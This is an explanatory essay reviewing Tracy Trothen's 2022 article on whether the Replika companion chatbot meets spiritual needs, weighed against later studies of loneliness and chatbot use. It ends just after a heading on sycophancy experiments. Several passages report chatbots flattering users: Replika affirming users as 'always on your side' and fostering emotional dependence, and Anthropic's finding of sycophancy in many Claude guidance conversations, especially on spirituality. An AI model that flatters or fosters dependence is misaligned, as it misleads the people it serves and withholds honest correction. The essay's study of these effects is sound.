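# Tracy J. Trothen on Replika as a Spiritual Enhancement Technology

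## What Trothen asked about Replika, and what "spiritual enhancement" means

Replika is a chatbot that its maker sells as a friend, partner or confidant. In March 2022 the Canadian ethicist Tracy J. Trothen published *Replika: Spiritual Enhancement Technology?* in the open-access journal *Religions*. Trothen (2022) asked whether talking to such a chatbot helps people meet three needs that chaplains assess in hospital patients, or makes those needs more acute. The needs are meaning and direction, self-worth and belonging, and love and reconciliation. Trothen concluded that Replika may help if it supplements human contact and spiritual expertise, but not if it replaces them.

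Trothen is a professor of ethics at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, with a joint post in religious studies and rehabilitation therapy. Trothen is also a certified specialist and supervisor-educator in spiritual care, the professional attention to religious, spiritual and existential needs that chaplains usually give in health care. The article draws on both fields. Trothen opens with an ethicist's complaint that writers on AI ethics had covered privacy, security, labour and military uses but had barely looked at spiritual effects. Trothen then examines those effects with a tool from chaplaincy.

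The article is a theoretical essay, and Trothen conducted no survey or interviews for it. Its only first-hand material is a short exchange with a Replika avatar. Trothen takes the three needs in turn and asks "what if" questions about each, relying on other researchers' studies of users for the facts. The essay appeared in *Ethics, Religion, and Spiritual Health*, an eleven-paper special issue of *Religions* that Trothen edited with Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion at East Carolina University. Another academic editor handled Trothen's submission. Trothen submitted the essay on 28 February 2022, and the journal accepted a revised version only 20 days later, on 20 March, after three anonymous reviewers had reported. Two of them asked for little beyond corrected typos, while the third objected to the whole design.

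### Replika in 2022 and now

Replika began after Eugenia Kuyda, a co-founder of the software company Luka, lost her best friend, Roman Mazurenko, in a car accident. She built a chatbot from the messages Mazurenko had left behind, and thousands of people used it to say goodbye. According to Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Luka launched Replika in 2017, reportedly as a "digital monument" to Mazurenko. It had more than six million users by 2019, and in 2022 its website claimed over ten million registered users, though many of them may no longer have been talking to it.

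A new user in 2022 signed up for free, or paid for a better voice, then chose one of six avatars and named it. The avatars could be male, female or non-binary, with a choice of skin, hair and eye colour. All six were young, slim and able-bodied. Trothen found an explanation only for their youth, which was that the avatar is supposed to be newly born. People could type, speak or use augmented reality, and they earned "coins" for every day they signed in. Replika asked questions, learned from the answers and talked increasingly like its user, so Trothen describes it as mostly a mirror image. It gently pushed back when users criticised themselves, but otherwise the company promised support: "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side."

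Trothen asked the Replika avatar how it could help with spirituality. It talked about peace and harmony and offered to provide the tools for them. When Trothen asked what the tools were, its answers were circular.

Replika is still on sale, and Vidler and Middleweek call it a leading companion app. Kuyda is no longer its chief executive. They report that after 2021 the app used GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, to select the replies that ranked best in a dataset of users' up-votes, which made its conversation more natural. Trothen, who relied on the company's website for technical details, mentions only supervised learning with an artificial neural network. Such apps now combine language models with scripted dialogue, and their makers market them for romance as well as friendship. A dispute over erotic role-play on Replika became a public crisis in early 2023. Character.ai and Chai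 are newer rivals. Replika's unofficial Reddit forum has 79,000 members.

### When a technology counts as a spiritual enhancement

In the article's title, Trothen asks whether Replika is a "spiritual enhancement technology", a phrase that draws on Trothen's earlier work. In a 2021 book, Mercer and Trothen sorted the technologies people use to improve themselves into five categories: physical, cognitive, moral, affective and spiritual. The categories overlap because a change in one part of a person's life affects the others. For instance, Trothen places psychedelic drugs in both the affective and spiritual categories.

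Trothen warns that readers may assume a technology makes people better merely because someone has called it an enhancement, and so defines the term. Under this definition, a technology may make people spiritually better if it has the potential to help them meet their core spiritual needs. Trothen takes the list of needs from Spiritual AIM, an assessment model for chaplains.

This definition sets a low bar because it requires only potential. A device can qualify and still do harm, so Trothen says that each technology's benefits and risks need to be weighed separately. The definition also separates the spiritual from the religious. Trothen lists the Smart Rosary, a bracelet that tracks its wearer's prayers, among the most obvious cases, but its religious purpose isn't enough to qualify it. It also has to do something for the wearer's sense of direction, worth or love. Paro, a robotic baby seal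 that moves and makes sounds when a patient holds or strokes it, has no religious content. But Trothen credits robot pets with easing the loneliness of isolated hospital patients, and loneliness bears directly on the need to belong, so Paro can qualify too. So can a chatbot whose maker never intended it for spiritual care.

Other writers define spiritual enhancement differently. In the Religions special issue, Ted Peters argued that superintelligence would not bring it, because greater intelligence has no built-in moral compass and Christian spirituality values love of God and neighbour more highly. For Peters, a person advances spiritually by coming to love the right things, whereas Trothen considers a person better off spiritually when a need is met. Trothen's definition is practical because people of any faith or none can use it, but it makes the whole inquiry depend on a list of needs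 taken from one model.

### Spiritual AIM and its three needs

Chaplains use the Spiritual Assessment and Intervention Model, or Spiritual AIM, to identify a person's main unmet spiritual need and plan a response. Michele Shields, a hospital chaplain in San Francisco, developed it over about twenty years of supervising trainees and passed it on mostly by word of mouth. Shields, Kestenbaum and Dunn (2014) described it in full, with three illustrative cases, in *Spiritual AIM and the work of the chaplain*, which appeared in print in 2015, the date Trothen gives. They wrote the paper because few existing models covered what the chaplain should do after the assessment and what result to look for.

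In the model, everyone has all three core spiritual needs. A crisis such as a terminal diagnosis brings one of them to the surface, and the person may suffer spiritual distress if it stays unmet. The model is based on object relations theory, according to which personality forms through early relationships, above all in the family. Shields and her co-workers add that later relationships can still meet the needs that early ones shaped. The chaplain therefore takes up a role towards the patient as well as recommending a remedy, and their relationship is supposed to heal the patient.

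The chaplain talks with the patient about whatever concerns the patient most, without using a questionnaire. The chaplain notes the kinds of question that come up, how the patient behaves, whom the patient blames, and the chaplain's own inner reaction. Blame is the most useful of these clues. People who need meaning do not know whom to blame, people who need self-worth blame themselves, and people who need reconciliation blame everyone else.

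| Core spiritual need | Signs that it is unmet | Caregiver's role | Outcome sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning and direction | A flood of large questions about purpose, identity, loss or God; much analysis and little attention to one's own desires | Guide | The person can name what matters most and make decisions accordingly |
| Self-worth and belonging to community | Self-blame, self-sacrifice, loneliness, fear of being a burden | Valuer | The person balances their own needs with other people's and feels part of a community |
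| To love and be loved, with reconciliation | Anger, mistrust, blame of others, little sense of one's own part in a broken relationship | Truth-teller | The person takes responsibility, forgives or repairs the relationship |

A case in *Spiritual AIM*, a slide presentation by Kestenbaum, James and Dunn (2021), illustrates the middle row. A Christian woman in her sixties with ovarian cancer said her support group had helped partly because others in it were worse off, and she felt terrible for thinking so. The chaplain took this as a sign that she put concern for others ahead of her own needs. In later sessions, the chaplain invited her to say more about her illness, praised her generosity towards her rather passive husband, and named the strain he caused her. By the end, she said she needed to talk to him and their adult children about her living will, which he had been reluctant to discuss.

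Someone who needs reconciliation requires different care. The chaplain has to stay with the person through their anger, help them reach the grief that often lies beneath it, and then confront them, kindly and more than once, about how their conduct affects other people. A chaplain who misjudges the person's need at the start can therefore give the wrong kind of care. The research team found that some patients initially seemed to have a different need from their underlying one, so it added a layer called "persona" to the model to remind chaplains to be a little sceptical of first impressions. Trothen likewise notes that behaviour often reveals more than how people describe themselves.

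### How far studies support the model

Trothen's abstract calls Spiritual AIM "established", which is fair, at least among chaplains, since over a hundred trainees had learned the model by 2017. *Spiritual AIM website live*, a Chaplaincy Innovation Lab announcement promoting the model, recommends it to social workers as well as chaplains and calls it "evidence-based", a stronger claim that needs some qualification.

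The main clinical study is a pilot, *What Impact Do Chaplains Have?*, in which Kestenbaum, Shields and colleagues (2017) recruited 31 outpatients with advanced cancer in San Francisco. Each patient had three sessions of 45 to 60 minutes with one of three chaplains over roughly six to eight weeks, and filled in the same questionnaires before and after. The chaplains judged that the main need was meaning and direction for eleven patients, self-worth for eleven and reconciliation for nine. All 31 finished, including six with no religious affiliation, and all but two said in exit interviews that they had benefited.

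The questionnaires recorded less change. Average scores showed statistically significant increases for faith (from 7.1 to 8.8), "fighting spirit" (10.7 to 11.8) and adaptive coping (30.2 to 32.6). Depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, quality of life and the sense of peace did not change significantly. Neither did the score for meaning, the need that comes first in the model, which fell from 11.8 to 10.6. The published results contain eighteen before-and-after comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance alone. Two of the three significant results also overlap, because fighting spirit is a component of adaptive coping. Without a comparison group, the study cannot separate the effects of the chaplains' work from those of the palliative care the patients were receiving at the same time, or from the passage of time. Kestenbaum and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a randomised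 trial.

They were also testing their own tool. Shields treated eleven of the patients, trained the other chaplains, and had written a book manuscript about the model, which *Taking your place at the table* (Kestenbaum, James and colleagues, 2015) disclosed as a competing interest. That paper is a candid account of the team's weekly meetings. In one exchange, a chaplain recalled that he had begun to think "self-worth" early in a first session, while a colleague going over the conversation had seen a move that belongs to meaning and direction as early as line 58. Some disagreement between colleagues is normal, but the model's usefulness as a measure depends on whether two chaplains working separately would name the same need for the same patient. The pilot could not establish that, because each patient's own chaplain made the assessment.

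Trothen relies on the other study for the claim that self-worth and belonging may be the most common need. In *Spiritual AIM: Assessment and Documentation of Spiritual Needs in Patients with Cancer*, Kestenbaum, McEniry and colleagues (2021) reviewed six months of chaplaincy notes from an outpatient palliative care clinic. Of 376 encounters, 292 had a documented spiritual assessment, and 163 of those (55.8%) identified self-worth and community as the need. This is good evidence that chaplains can record their assessments in the model's terms, but it cannot show that the assessments were right, and it covers only cancer patients at a single clinic. In the earlier pilot, self-worth had no such lead, and the results varied with age. Kestenbaum and colleagues report it as the main need of 54% of patients under 60 and 11% of older ones. Companion chatbots tend to attract younger people, so Trothen's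 guess may well hold for Replika's users, but neither study assessed them.

Outsiders have also been cautious. Nissen, Viftrup and Hvidt (2021), in *The Process of Spiritual Care*, commend Spiritual AIM as one of the few approaches that cover every stage from finding a need to evaluating the care. They trace it to a Lutheran perspective and accept that it now includes other faiths, but leave its use with secular patients as a question for research. That question matters for Trothen's article because Replika is sold to the general public. The pilot's unaffiliated patients are encouraging, but there were only six of them. Galchutt (2024), in *Spiritual assessment models for palliative care chaplains*, reviewed five models and concluded that studies of validity and reliability had yet to be done. A critical review of five recent models in *Rethinking Spiritual Assessment* (2024) found "key design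 weaknesses".

### Objections to the yardstick

Some scholars doubt that anyone should use a model to assess spirituality. Trothen cites Emily Trancik, who worried in a 2013 article in *Christian Bioethics* that assessment tools reduce a person's spirituality to something linear and quantifiable and lose the person's story. Trothen concedes that some tools, used alone, do force people into categories, but defends Spiritual AIM because it follows a process, allows for needs that change with relationships and circumstances, and should be only one of a caregiver's resources.

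This answer is reasonable for chaplains at a bedside, but it fits Trothen's own use of the model less well. Trothen assesses no individual, so to that extent Trancik's worry about flattening a person's life story does not apply. However, Trothen uses the three needs as fixed headings, without the safeguards of a patient who can correct them or a second tool used alongside them. Trothen partly acknowledges this by calling the model a good starting point, open to other interpretations and not the only way to understand the spiritual effects of AI.

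The third peer reviewer was blunter, writing in a review *Religions* published with Trothen's replies that the article "feels a bit like a setup". The reviewer objected that Trothen was judging Replika for a purpose it was never meant to serve, and was taking the validity and reliability of Spiritual AIM for granted. In the reviewer's view, these two problems made the article read like a promotion of Spiritual AIM, and "self-referencing" strengthened that impression. The reviewer also argued that a caregiver who arrives with three ready-made needs and fits the patient into one of them could seem very like a bot. The review did credit the article with a professional contribution, within narrow limits and with many qualifications.

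Trothen replied by restating the aim of showing that companion chatbots may have spiritual effects whether or not they were built for spiritual care, and that ethicists should therefore consider those effects. Trothen added a few sentences to clarify this, cut a few others, and emphasized more that the model is dynamic and process-oriented.

That answers the complaint about purpose. People often judge products by their side effects, and questions about loneliness and love are fair when a program's maker advertises it as a caring friend. The charge of promotion is also weaker after the revisions. Trothen is not one of the model's developers, and the only items in the published reference list connected to Trothen are a co-written book and a chapter from a co-edited one. Still, Shields or Kestenbaum wrote or co-wrote every source the article cites in support of Spiritual AIM. On validity, the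 revisions change the tone but add no evidence, so that charge stands. It does not invalidate the article, because a list of needs can prompt good questions without being a proven measuring instrument. But a verdict such as "Replika meets this need better than that one" is only as firm as the division into needs.

Trothen did not reply directly to the reviewer's remark about bot-like caregivers, unless the added emphasis on process counts as a reply. The remark deserved one, because Trothen goes on to compare Replika with a skilled and perceptive professional, and real chaplains vary. The pilot offers slight evidence against the reviewer's worry. One patient quoted by Kestenbaum and colleagues complained that the chaplain hadn't followed enough of a template and had never steered the conversation to God, faith or spirituality.

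## Self-worth and belonging: can a chatbot be company?

Trothen thinks that, of the three core spiritual needs, Replika can help most with self-worth and belonging, but sees both "the greatest promise, and perhaps the greatest danger" there. Both come from the same features of the app. People with this need fear being a burden, which they can't be to a chatbot. They are used to attending to others, but Replika keeps asking about them. Because it doesn't judge, they may tell it things, especially angry things, that they would keep from a person. But users who find Replika easier than people may start to spend less time with people. Its maker also built it for one user at a time, so it doesn't give them a group to belong to.

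The article treats feeling less lonely, valuing oneself, and belonging to a community together, though each can occur without the others. A chatbot might ease a lonely evening without changing what its user thinks of themselves, or make them more confident without adding anyone to their life. Trothen partly recognises this, writing that Replika may help with loneliness "and even self-worth" but that community may be "more of a stumbling block". Trothen hopes that company will build self-worth and that people with more self-worth will reach out to others. In 2022 the evidence for this was mostly users' self-reports.

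### Two early studies of Replika users

Trothen's main evidence on loneliness comes from *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (Ta, Griffith and colleagues, 2020). The researchers downloaded 4,434 reviews of Replika from the Google Play store and kept the 1,854 that mentioned social support. Of these, 77% described companionship and 45% emotional support. These percentages don't measure how many users felt supported, because the researchers excluded every review that didn't mention support.

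In spring 2019, Ta and colleagues also recruited 66 users through social media sites such as Facebook and Reddit, and asked them two open questions about what they liked about interacting with Replika and whether it had affected them. Forty-three described companionship and 32 described emotional support, while 23 said that it had made no difference or that they weren't sure. The researchers didn't measure loneliness before and after people used Replika. They warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that their study can't compare a chatbot's support with a person's. Trothen repeats the warning about comparison.

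The study provides less evidence on self-worth. Ta and colleagues sorted the answers using an existing scheme, in which the category closest to self-worth is "appraisal support", meaning feedback on a person's skills, abilities and intrinsic value. Only 13 of the 66 users mentioned it. The scheme defines companionship as strengthening a person's sense of belonging, but the comments in that category are mostly about having something to talk to when, as one reviewer wrote, "all your friends are busy". Trothen also writes that almost all of the 66 felt valued and appreciated, and that about half experienced mutual self-disclosure, but Ta and colleagues report neither finding. Their closest theme to feeling valued is emotional support, which includes feeling loved and cared for, and fewer than half of the users described it.

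Some users say that Replika makes them feel worth something. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* describes a later study of romantic relationships with the app, in which a 37-year-old woman said that, unlike her former partners, it made her feel "valuable and wanted". Testimony like this shows that some people feel this way, but not how common the feeling is or whether it lasts.

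Trothen's other main source is a 2021 study by Marita Skjuve and colleagues, who interviewed 18 people who had become friends with their Replika. Most had started out of curiosity. As they came to trust it, they told it more, and they still valued the relationship when they later talked to it less often. They described it as accepting and understanding, and felt better for having it. Some connected more with other people, while others became more isolated and relied increasingly on Replika. The interviews are good evidence of how such a friendship develops, but they can't show how often one does or what happened to users who gave up, because Skjuve's team spoke only to people who had formed one.

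Trothen reports this study inconsistently. Early in the article, Trothen cites it for the claim that stigma, or the fear of it, was the only significant downside researchers had found so far. Later, Trothen cites it for the participants who became more isolated. Isolation is the more serious harm, since the need in question is partly for community. Trothen does connect the two, suggesting that people who feel stigmatised for their attachment to a bot may withdraw further.

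### What trials and long-term surveys have found since

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested Replika itself. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with it or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, or in a measure of social health that included the statement "I feel I belong in my community". With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect, and the participants had not sought out a companion. Still, its results do not support the idea that Replika relieves loneliness in general.

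The trial also gives little support to the fear of obsession. Four weeks after it ended, only 14 of 65 people in the Replika group said they had kept using the app, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group who had kept using theirs.

Another result is relevant to Trothen's hope that users will reach out. The Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect than the word-game group after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but the difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people. Their three questions asked only whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment, so Replika would also have raised the scores if it had made those needs more acute. They measured self-esteem too but did not publish a comparison of the two groups, so their published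 results do not test Trothen's claim about self-worth.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a University of British Columbia news release, describes a second trial, which compared a chatbot with a person. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and co-workers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting an unfamiliar fellow student, writing a one-sentence journal entry, or chatting with "Sam", a bot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did and expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suggests that people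 feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it, and with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". If Li is right, a bot that gives support but cannot receive it is poorly suited to people who doubt their own worth. Dunn cautions that students have many chances to meet people and that more isolated groups, such as elderly adults, might gain more.

Other experiments suggest that the benefit is brief. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked for a month to AI systems that the researchers had adjusted to seek or avoid a relationship. The relationship-seeking versions made people feel slightly better in the moment, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this advantage shrank with repeated use. Those versions produced no detectable gain in emotional or social health. In *How AI and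 Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different voices and topics of conversation for four weeks and detected no significant effects of those conditions on loneliness or contact with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made a difference.

Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites more favourable research, in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did. This is compatible with the less favourable findings if the relief comes during or soon after a conversation and then wears off.

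Long-term surveys give more reason for concern, though they are weaker evidence of causation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or confided in them more spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others in person had lower well-being. The associations were small (standardised coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17 for in-person time). Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only in the second survey, so chatbot use may have reduced time with people, or people with little company may have turned to chatbots. Their measure of well-being combined loneliness and belonging with life satisfaction, mood and social support, and did not include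 self-worth.

Chatbot use and loneliness probably each contribute to the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The analyses were exploratory and, according to the abstract, should be interpreted with caution.

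An experiment with general assistants strengthens the case that chatbots displace human company. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited 625 people and paid the treatment group $80 each to give up AI assistants for two weeks. That group became less lonely and spent more time with other people. Few people use an assistant mainly as a friend, so the effect of giving up Replika could be larger or smaller. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a scoping review, treats displacement as documented in some groups of users but says its causal effect across the population has not yet been measured, which seems about right.

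Trothen was therefore too ready to accept that Replika can alleviate loneliness. The better evidence suggests that chatbots lift mood slightly but not lastingly, and that heavy users may see less of other people. The effects may depend a good deal on the user. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely, but also more anxious about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. Students with more support from other people got more of the benefit and less of the harm. This favours Trothen's advice to use Replika only alongside human company, but it also means that the most isolated users, whom the app might seem to suit best, may gain least.

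### The argument from otherness

Even if Replika did relieve loneliness, Trothen doubts that it could make anyone part of a community. The reason is theological, and Trothen takes it from Mayra Rivera's 2007 book *The Touch of Transcendence*. For Rivera, relationship in the Christian sense means truly encountering someone different from oneself and coming closer to God by doing so. The argument depends on the doctrine of the imago Dei, according to which God made humans in God's own image. No human is a perfect copy, and each is unique, so Christians see more of God by meeting many different people. Trothen applies this to Replika in three steps:

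1. To belong to a community, a person has to encounter others who are unlike them.
2. The user largely shapes Replika, so a person talking to it mostly meets a reflection of themselves.
3. Replika alone therefore cannot give its user the experience of belonging.

Trothen puts the conclusion as a question, but the article leaves little doubt about the answer.

Readers who don't share Rivera's faith have no obvious reason to accept that belonging requires difference. This is awkward because Trothen's definition of spiritual enhancement covers people of any faith or none. Many communities also form around likeness, such as cancer support groups, whose members belong together partly because they share an illness. These members may need one another to be independent more than they need one another to be different. Each has a life of their own, can notice when somebody is missing, and can need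 help. Li's remark about giving something back supports this weaker, secular version of the premise.

The claim that the user largely shapes Replika has become less convincing. Trothen acknowledged that a neural network also contains "fragments of other people's thoughts and experiences", but judged that the user's influence was still greater. There was reason to doubt this even before 2022, because different users seemed to be getting the same lines. A reviewer quoted by Ta and colleagues complained that Replika talked about living in a cloud with terrible weather, "just like all the other Replikas". Vidler and Middleweek found the word "scripted" 1,378 times in 14,081 forum posts and comments from 2017 to 2020.

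Today's companion chatbots run on large language models, which learn from the writing of a vast number of people before a user types anything. Most of what the program can draw on is therefore other people's writing, and the user adds only a little. A user can easily get an idea from the chatbot that would never have occurred to them.

Replika draws on a wide range of material, but talking to it still doesn't amount to meeting another person. When Replika began ranking replies by users' up-votes, other people began to influence what it said, but only by choosing the replies they liked. Such a system can draw on millions of people and still leave out much of what makes them hard to live with. Trothen's argument still works if its middle step changes from "the user shapes Replika" to "Replika has no life of its own to which the user must adjust", because it then doesn't depend on how much of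 the text comes from the user.

Trothen leaves open one objection that would defeat even the revised argument. Some theologians question whether humans alone bear God's image, and Trothen suggests that other life forms, "potentially including AI", might bear it too. If a chatbot did, talking to it could count as an encounter with an other. Trothen recommends studying the question further and does not rely on this possibility.

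Another, simpler reason for the conclusion is that one companion is not a community. Trothen accepts that a community needn't gather in one place, citing the theologian Diana Butler Bass, who distinguished two Greek words for the body when writing about online church during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Sarx* means flesh, while *soma* can also mean a social body whose members share convictions and work together. Trothen asks whether Replika could connect its user to a social body of this kind. The app's unofficial Reddit forum does something similar. Its members report faults, describe their feelings and support one another, so any belonging they find there is with other people who use Replika.

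### One-sided affection and chosen illusion

Trothen also considers whether a relationship has to be mutual to be good. The philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar argued in 2021 that real mutual emotional engagement may not be necessary. On this view, a chatbot can offer distraction, joy, a chance to reflect on the day, the feeling of not being alone and "an unquestionable steadiness of attention". Trothen is sympathetic, and points out that people have good relationships with young children and animals even though these relationships are not fully reciprocal.

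Those examples show that a good relationship can be unequal, but Trothen needs them to show that it can be good when only one party feels anything. A child or a dog gives back less than an adult friend, or something different, but still feels something for the person who looks after it. Weber-Guskar's list is more persuasive, since a person can have everything on it without being loved in return. But it includes company and conversation, not membership of a community.

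One-sidedness is a particular problem for people who doubt their worth. Trothen says affirmation must seem genuine to have value. Users may find Replika's praise empty if they remember that it is a program, but they are deceived if they forget. Following Weber-Guskar, Trothen responds that deceiving oneself differs from deceiving others and may be more acceptable. People choose to feel for characters in films, for example, and children choose to have imaginary friends. Trothen then asks when the pretence stops being a choice.

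Many users seem able to stay attached to a chatbot while knowing it isn't human. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (*Digital Companionship*, 2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviewed 30, and found that some were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had human qualities such as sentience. People interviewed for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* often began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real. Ta and colleagues suggest that users trust Replika more because it isn't human and cannot retaliate. The difficulty is therefore less severe than it looks, although it is easier for users to tell an interviewer that a bot isn't real than to keep that in mind when they talk to it late at night.

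Anthropomorphism may also make a chatbot seem more helpful than it is. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants who attributed more human qualities to Replika were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with other people (a correlation of 0.71 by day 21). Yet these participants scored no better on the separate measure of social health. This should make readers cautious about the early interviews and reviews, which recorded only what users believed Replika had done for them.

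An account of self-deception also leaves out the role of Luka, the company that chose to have Replika express feelings and needs and advertised it as a companion "who cares". A novelist also invites readers to pretend, but the characters don't say they miss the reader. Trothen mentions deception by others but spends most of the discussion on what users choose to believe.

Those expressions of need can lead users to feel responsible for the bot. Trothen imagined a sensitive, giving person who felt obliged to spend time with their avatar and neglected their friends. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health, written on Replika's Reddit forum between 2017 and 2021, and found that some users already believed Replika had needs and emotions they had to attend to. The study found that this kind of emotional dependence resembled patterns in human relationships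 and contributed to harm. Because the posts came from an online forum, they can't show how many users are affected. But the people most at risk are probably those Trothen hoped to help, because they already put everyone else first. Replika was supposed to turn their attention back to themselves, but some of them come to feel responsible for it too.

### Avatars and the dead

Trothen objects that users learn who counts in a community from Replika's avatars, which were all young, slim and able-bodied in 2022. An older or disabled user who could not create an avatar resembling themselves might feel invalidated, or doubt that Replika could understand them. Trothen recommends that developers involve a wider range of people in design. The concern is reasonable, but Trothen cites no users who felt this way. It is also in tension with Trothen's argument from otherness, that Replika resembles its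 user too closely. The two can be reconciled, since people want a community to include some members who are like them and some who aren't, but Trothen doesn't try to do so. Manoli and colleagues report that users can now personalise their avatars and create several. That would ease the problem only if the options include older, larger and disabled bodies.

Finally, Trothen asks whether a chatbot could keep people connected to a community that includes the dead, since Replika grew out of a bot that imitated Kuyda's dead friend. Such a bot might help mourners work through their grief and say goodbye, but it might also help them pretend that nobody has died. Trothen thinks this danger may outweigh the benefit in a "death-denying culture", but cites no research on bereaved users. The worry also applies less to Replika than to the earlier bot, because a new user would have to teach the avatar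 to imitate someone they had lost.

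## Meaning and reconciliation: can a chatbot guide and correct?

Trothen expects Replika to help less with the other two core spiritual needs, meaning and reconciliation. These call for a guide and a truth-teller, but Replika mostly offers affirmation. Trothen thinks it is "of only modest help" to people with large questions about life, and that it may harm people who blame everyone else.

### Circular answers and the disliked aunt

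Trothen tested Replika as a guide only once, in the short exchange about spirituality, and the avatar never explained the tools it had offered. This is weak evidence, because Trothen was asking Replika about itself and did not bring it a real loss or decision. Still, the avatar asks no questions in the lines Trothen printed, whereas a chaplain would probably have begun by asking what was on Trothen's mind.

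A spiritual caregiver acting as a guide asks people how they got through earlier losses, reflects their emotions back to them, and refers them to experts for financial or ethical decisions. Trothen thinks Replika can do a little of this. It can name an emotion, keep someone company without dismissing their questions, and encourage a person who has decided to make a letter or video for their family, though it probably wouldn't suggest doing so. Used alone, Replika may add to the questions of people who are already wondering what life means. They may start to wonder what Replika is, and what is special about humans if a machine can talk like one.

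Trothen's other example is a user who dislikes an aunt. The dislike may have come up in earlier conversations with Replika, but Trothen doubts that the chatbot could help the user explore whether they are directing unresolved feelings about God at the aunt, which therapists call transference. A trained caregiver might notice this possibility by connecting things the user has said at different times, and ask about it. The caregiver might be wrong, and Trothen suggests asking only if the rest of the user's story points that way.

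Trothen gives several reasons for these failures without separating them. The technology of 2022 caused Replika's circular answers and its inability to explore a subject at length or suggest what to do next. Trothen allowed for progress, writing that AI was not as "insightfully proactive" as a professional, "at least not yet". Current language models can talk about a loss for hours, suggest a letter to the family, explain what transference is and make connections. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude, its general-purpose chatbot, whether some text messages were anxious and clingy. A newer version of Claude replied that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This reply is close to what the aunt example requires, although Anthropic chose the case to illustrate an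 improvement.

Blind ratings also suggest that the technology has improved. In *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer (2026) gave a GPT model textbooks and ethical guidelines from family therapy, and a 24-year-old volunteer talked to it for an hour about her relationship. Twelve experienced supervisors rated the transcript without knowing that the therapist was a machine. They judged it moderately competent and took it for an early-career clinician with less than 500 hours of experience. They criticised its pacing, rapport with the client and attention to culture and context. This was a single conversation, and it wasn't about God or death, but even a beginner's competence is well beyond anything in Trothen's exchange.

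Replika's purpose creates a problem that a better model does not solve. A companion advertised as "always on your side" is unlikely to suggest that a user's dislike of an aunt is really about something else. Trothen is inconsistent on this point. In the discussion of meaning, she praises Replika for trying not to take sides, but she later treats it as a flattering mirror.

General-purpose chatbots have a milder form of the same problem. Researchers call it sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when disagreement would be more accurate or useful. Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic grader, itself a Claude model, found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality, the highest rate for any topic. The grader looked for signs such as willingness to push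 back, so it may have counted some ordinary respect for people's beliefs as sycophancy. Even so, the figure suggests that affirmation can take the place of guidance on the questions that concern Trothen.

Replika also knows only what its user tells it, and more fluent language doesn't change that. This matters most for reconciliation.

### The case for a human truth-teller

Trothen argues that people who blame others for a broken relationship need to hear other points of view and hard observations about themselves, but doubts that Replika can provide these. Its maker designed it to be caring and empathetic, so it isn't good at confrontation. It also can't see how its users treat other people, and someone may present themselves to the avatar as kind and gentle, then be hostile to a caregiver or relative. Trothen concludes that Replika may entrench "the illusion that we are not to blame".

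Replika's gentle pushback against self-criticism may help someone with low self-worth, but it could hold back someone who needs reconciliation. When such a person first admits to being at fault, the bot may treat the admission as negative self-talk and discourage it.

An invented example illustrates Trothen's point. A man tells a chatbot that his sister shouted at him on the phone after work kept him from visiting their mother in hospital on Sunday. He had only said he would try to visit, and he adds that his sister always plays the martyr. An affirming bot replies that he has had a hard week, that he never actually promised to come, and that he deserves to be spoken to with respect. All of this may be true, but the bot doesn't mention how Sunday went for his sister, and he ends the conversation more certain that she owes him an apology.

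A chaplain on the mother's ward lets him be angry, then asks what his sister did on Sunday. He says that she sat with their mother while the doctor gave them bad news. The chaplain has also seen him snap at the nurses whenever they mention the prognosis. She tells him that he seems frightened for his mother, and that his sister faced the news without him or even a call from him. He is annoyed, but when she brings it up again two days later, he rings his sister that evening. The chaplain had an advantage because she had seen how he behaved, but she too had heard only his side of the quarrel. If his sister had bullied him for years, pressing him to make peace could have done harm.

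### What the sycophancy experiments found

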